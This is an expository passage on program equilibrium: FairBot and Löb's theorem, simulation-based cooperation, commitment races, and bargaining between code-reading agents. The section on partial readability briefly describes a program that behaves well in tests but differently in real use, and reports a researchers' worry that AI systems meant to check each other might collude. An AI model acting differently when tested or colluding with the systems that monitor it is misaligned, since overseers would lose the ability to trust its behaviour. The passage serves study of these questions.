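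Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, argues that CDT isn't an adequate framework for such programs. A program produces its decision only after the other program has read its code, and the benefit comes from that reading. This argument is about the program's choice, whereas the programmer's earlier choice does cause the other program to cooperate. If a program could deliberate afresh when it ran, CDT would recommend defecting, because the other program would already have read its code.

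In the harvest game, the second mover can submit a program that returns help, and the first mover can submit one that helps only if hers returns it. He then gets 3 and she gets 2. If her program didn't return help, his wouldn't help her, and she would get 0. This solves the problem of Gauthier's retiring farmer, as long as she can't switch off the machine after the first harvest.

### Cooperation without an exact copy

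Tennenholtz's program is fragile. Critch points out that it would defect against a version of itself that differed only by an irrelevant comment in the code, or one written in another programming language. He discusses a sturdier program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't.

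Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the limit on the length of proofs is high enough. They seem bound to defect, since each needs proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Critch says that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove the statement "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. The system can prove from FairBot's code that if there is a short enough proof of p, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove p, and each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, so Critch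 proved a version that does. His result also covers programs with different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will.

Similar programs can still get very different payoffs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) match a program like FairBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite choices. The FairBot-like program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Neither program finds the proof it searches for, and the mirror image cooperates and gets 0.

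Another approach is to simulate the opponent's program. Two programs that simulated each other might never finish, so Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability and otherwise copies what the opponent does against it. The process ends because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without starting another. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this type treat two opponents alike if they act alike.

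Reading code has worked less well in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

### Too many equilibria

Conditional commitments don't require computers. A shop can promise to match any competitor's price, and a divorcing spouse can hire a lawyer known to be flexible only with other flexible lawyers. But such commitments can be circular. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, they can't both keep their promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by making each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment, rather than on what the other finally does.

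Kalai and colleagues proved that in any two-player game, conditional commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself whatever the other did. Players may also make no commitment and play the original game. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for players who randomise independently, but Kalai and colleagues also allow joint lotteries.

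Players can do much better with a joint lottery than by randomising independently. In an example from an earlier version of the article, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, two firms decide whether to enter a market. Each gets 1 if both enter, a firm that enters alone gets 10, and a firm that stays out gets 0. If they randomise independently, the best equal payoff they can reach is about 2.8 each on average, but a lottery over which of them enters gives them 5 each. Each firm supplies a random number, and the sum decides the winner in a way that neither can change the odds alone. If the firms submit different plans, each enters, so the other gets at most 1.

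These theorems show that cooperation is possible, but they don't determine which agreement the players will reach. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 10 and get nothing if they disagree. For every possible division, there is an equilibrium in which both submit a program that accepts that division from an exact copy of itself and refuses everything else. If the division is 9 for Ann and 1 for Bob, Bob can't gain by submitting a different program, because he would then get 0.

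This equilibrium depends on a threat, since Ann's program would leave her with nothing rather than accept 8. Subgame perfection would rule out this threat if Ann still had a choice when the talks failed, but she made her only choice when she submitted the program.

Both Nash equilibria of the original lane game remain equilibria here. In another equilibrium, a lottery picks each of those two outcomes 40 per cent of the time, and the lane falls into disrepair the other 20 per cent. Each farmer then gets 2 on average, the most either can get if the other punishes a change of plan. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that players need substantial coordination to achieve anything better than mutual punishment.

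DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, the players agree on which better outcome they want and only need a way to rely on each other. In a bargaining problem, they disagree about which of several efficient outcomes to choose, and each may try to force the other to accept the one they prefer. The harvest game is mainly a collective action problem, and the lane game is a bargaining problem.

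Lotteries make the distinction less clear. In the harvest game, the second mover could submit a program that returns the help only 40 per cent of the time. The first mover would then get 1.2 on average from helping, still more than the 1 he gets at home, and the second mover would get 2.6 instead of 2. DiGiovanni notes that the prisoner's dilemma can also become a bargaining problem in this way.

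### Two firm programs in the lane game

Suppose each farmer can submit either a compromising program or a firm one. If both programs are compromising, a coin toss decides whether the first mover continues or the second mover maintains the lane alone, which is worth 2.5 to each on average. The first mover's firm program stops regardless of the other program, and the second mover's firm program refuses to maintain the lane alone whenever the first mover stops. A compromising program gives way to a firm one. The first mover's payoff is listed first in each cell.

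| | Her program compromises | Her program is set to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| His program compromises | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 3 |
| His program is set to stop regardless | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

A farmer who is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will submit the compromising program has a higher expected payoff from the firm one. If both are 90 per cent sure, each expects 2.7 from the firm program and 2.45 from the compromising one, so both submit the firm program. The machines read each other's instructions perfectly, but neither has an instruction to give way, so the lane falls into disrepair and both farmers get 0.

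Crawford's bargainers, who committed themselves to incompatible demands, had the same problem. Each farmer here chose well given his or her beliefs and treated the other's program as fixed, as independence requires. Moving the choice earlier gives them a new game at that earlier date, with its own threats.

### Commitment races

The second mover would do better if she could show her neighbour a firm program before he wrote his, because his best response would then be to compromise. He would like to show her one first for the same reason. Writers on AI and decision theory call this a commitment race. Agents who care only about consequences have a reason to commit as early as possible, when they know least about each other and have had little time to think. Two agents might each resolve to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand, and find out only later that they disagree about what is fair.

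Being first depends on who learns of whose commitment while still able to respond, so it doesn't require acting first. A farmer who learns that his neighbour is firm has reason to give way, so he might do better not to find out, provided she expects him to stay ignorant. This resembles Schelling's advice to be unreachable when someone is about to make a threat, but it is stranger because the information the farmer avoids could come from his own reasoning about his neighbour.

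DiGiovanni argues that FDT doesn't end the race, even though its followers don't give way just because they have learned of a threat. If two agents both refuse to let such knowledge affect their demands, they are back to choosing simultaneously, as in the table above. Each still has reason to be firm if she expects the other to give way, and the two may start with different expectations.

DiGiovanni doesn't expect reckless demands to be normal, because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He thinks capable agents will probably avoid disastrous conflicts, but that some people are too confident that they will.

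### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

One proposed remedy is to accept unfair offers often enough to avoid most of the damage, but not often enough to make them more profitable than fair ones. Suppose Bob thinks an even split of 10 is fair, and Ann offers him 4 and keeps 6. If he accepts with a probability just under 5/6, her expected payoff is just under 6 × 5/6 = 5, slightly less than she would get by offering him 5.

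| Offer to Bob | Bob accepts with probability just under | Ann expects just under | Bob expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5/6 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 5/7 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 5/9 | 5 | 0.6 |

This is better for Bob than refusing every unfair offer, which would get him nothing if Ann had already committed to offering 4. The same approach works in the lane game. If the second mover maintains the lane with a probability just under two thirds, stopping is worth just under 2 to the first mover, so he gains nothing by stopping rather than continuing. If he stops anyway, she expects about 1.3, compared with 0 if she always refused.

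Under this remedy, Bob can do better by breaking his rule. Once Ann has offered 4, he gets 4 by accepting but expects only 3.3 by following the rule. If he is free to choose at that moment, he should accept, according to CDT. He needs a program or some other commitment to make the rule believable, or else a theory such as FDT, under which he has reason to follow it.

Also, when Ann offers 4 instead of 5 under this rule, she loses almost nothing on average, while Bob loses about 1.7. He could make her lose more by refusing more often, but he would then lose more too. So the rule removes her incentive to make unfair offers but gives her little reason to avoid them.

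The rule works best if people agree about what is fair. Suppose Ann sincerely thinks she deserves 6 because she did more of the work. Bob disagrees, so they have a one-in-six chance of getting nothing, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. If she thinks she deserves 7, the risk is two in seven.

DiGiovanni's main objection is that the policy removes the danger only if nearly everyone adopts it. Bob hopes that Ann will adjust her offer to his rule, but he chose the rule so that he wouldn't have to adjust to her. Ann may conclude that most people give in to firm demands and reason the same way.

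Yudkowsky has suggested another way for agents with different ideas of fairness to reach agreement. Each begins with the outcome she thinks fair and then makes concessions that leave both sides worse off. For example, she might move from 100 each to 98 for herself and 99 for the other, and then to 96 and 98. They may agree on an outcome that wastes something but is better than a fight, and neither gains by exaggerating what is fair.

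DiGiovanni accepts that this works once both sides have agreed to the procedure, but doubts that both will agree. If Ann expects Bob to back down without it, she may refuse to take part, because a guarantee against the worst outcome could encourage him to demand more. Bob could promise to demand no more than he would have without the procedure, but Ann would find that promise hard to check, because it depends on what he would have done in a situation that never arose.

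### When others can read only part of a program

So far each program could read all of the other. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can change what her program does without changing what the other program observes, the equilibria without randomisation have the same outcomes as in the original game.

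For example, the first mover in the harvest game might test his neighbour's program on a few invented cases. If she can write a program that returns "help" in every test but not in the real harvest, the tests give him no reason to trust it. The assurance then fails, as it did under Nash's test, while the threat in the lane game can survive.

In Duclaux and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could support and the amount that a model of evolution selected. But they also worry that AI systems that are supposed to check each other might collude instead. Many such systems are also hard to read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) that a neural network's parameters mean little to another agent, so they have language models write strategies as readable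 code.

If a player must give up some payoff to simulate an opponent, a smaller sacrifice isn't always better. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) gives examples in which a small sacrifice benefits both players, and others in which it benefits only the simulator. In one game, the players cooperate as long as neither expects the other to guess a password. If simulation required only a small sacrifice, the password would be easy to discover, so both players prefer the sacrifice to be too large for simulation to be worthwhile.

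Simulation can hurt the player who uses it, even when it is free and optional. The lane game suggests why. If the first mover can't see his neighbour's program, he may stop, assuming that she will maintain the lane, and get 3. If she knows that he can see it, she has reason to submit a program that refuses, so he continues and gets only 2.

Randomisation causes another difficulty. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) finds that, in a simple trust game, simulation makes better equilibria possible if it reveals exactly what the other player will do, but not if it reveals only the probabilities. Suppose the first mover in the harvest game can pay a small fee to learn how likely his neighbour is to return his help. She needs to return it only about one time in three to make him willing to help. But if she returns it only that often, he expects a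 payoff of about 1, the same as if he had stayed at home, so he has no reason to pay the fee. If he doesn't check, she has no reason to return the help at all, so he stays at home.
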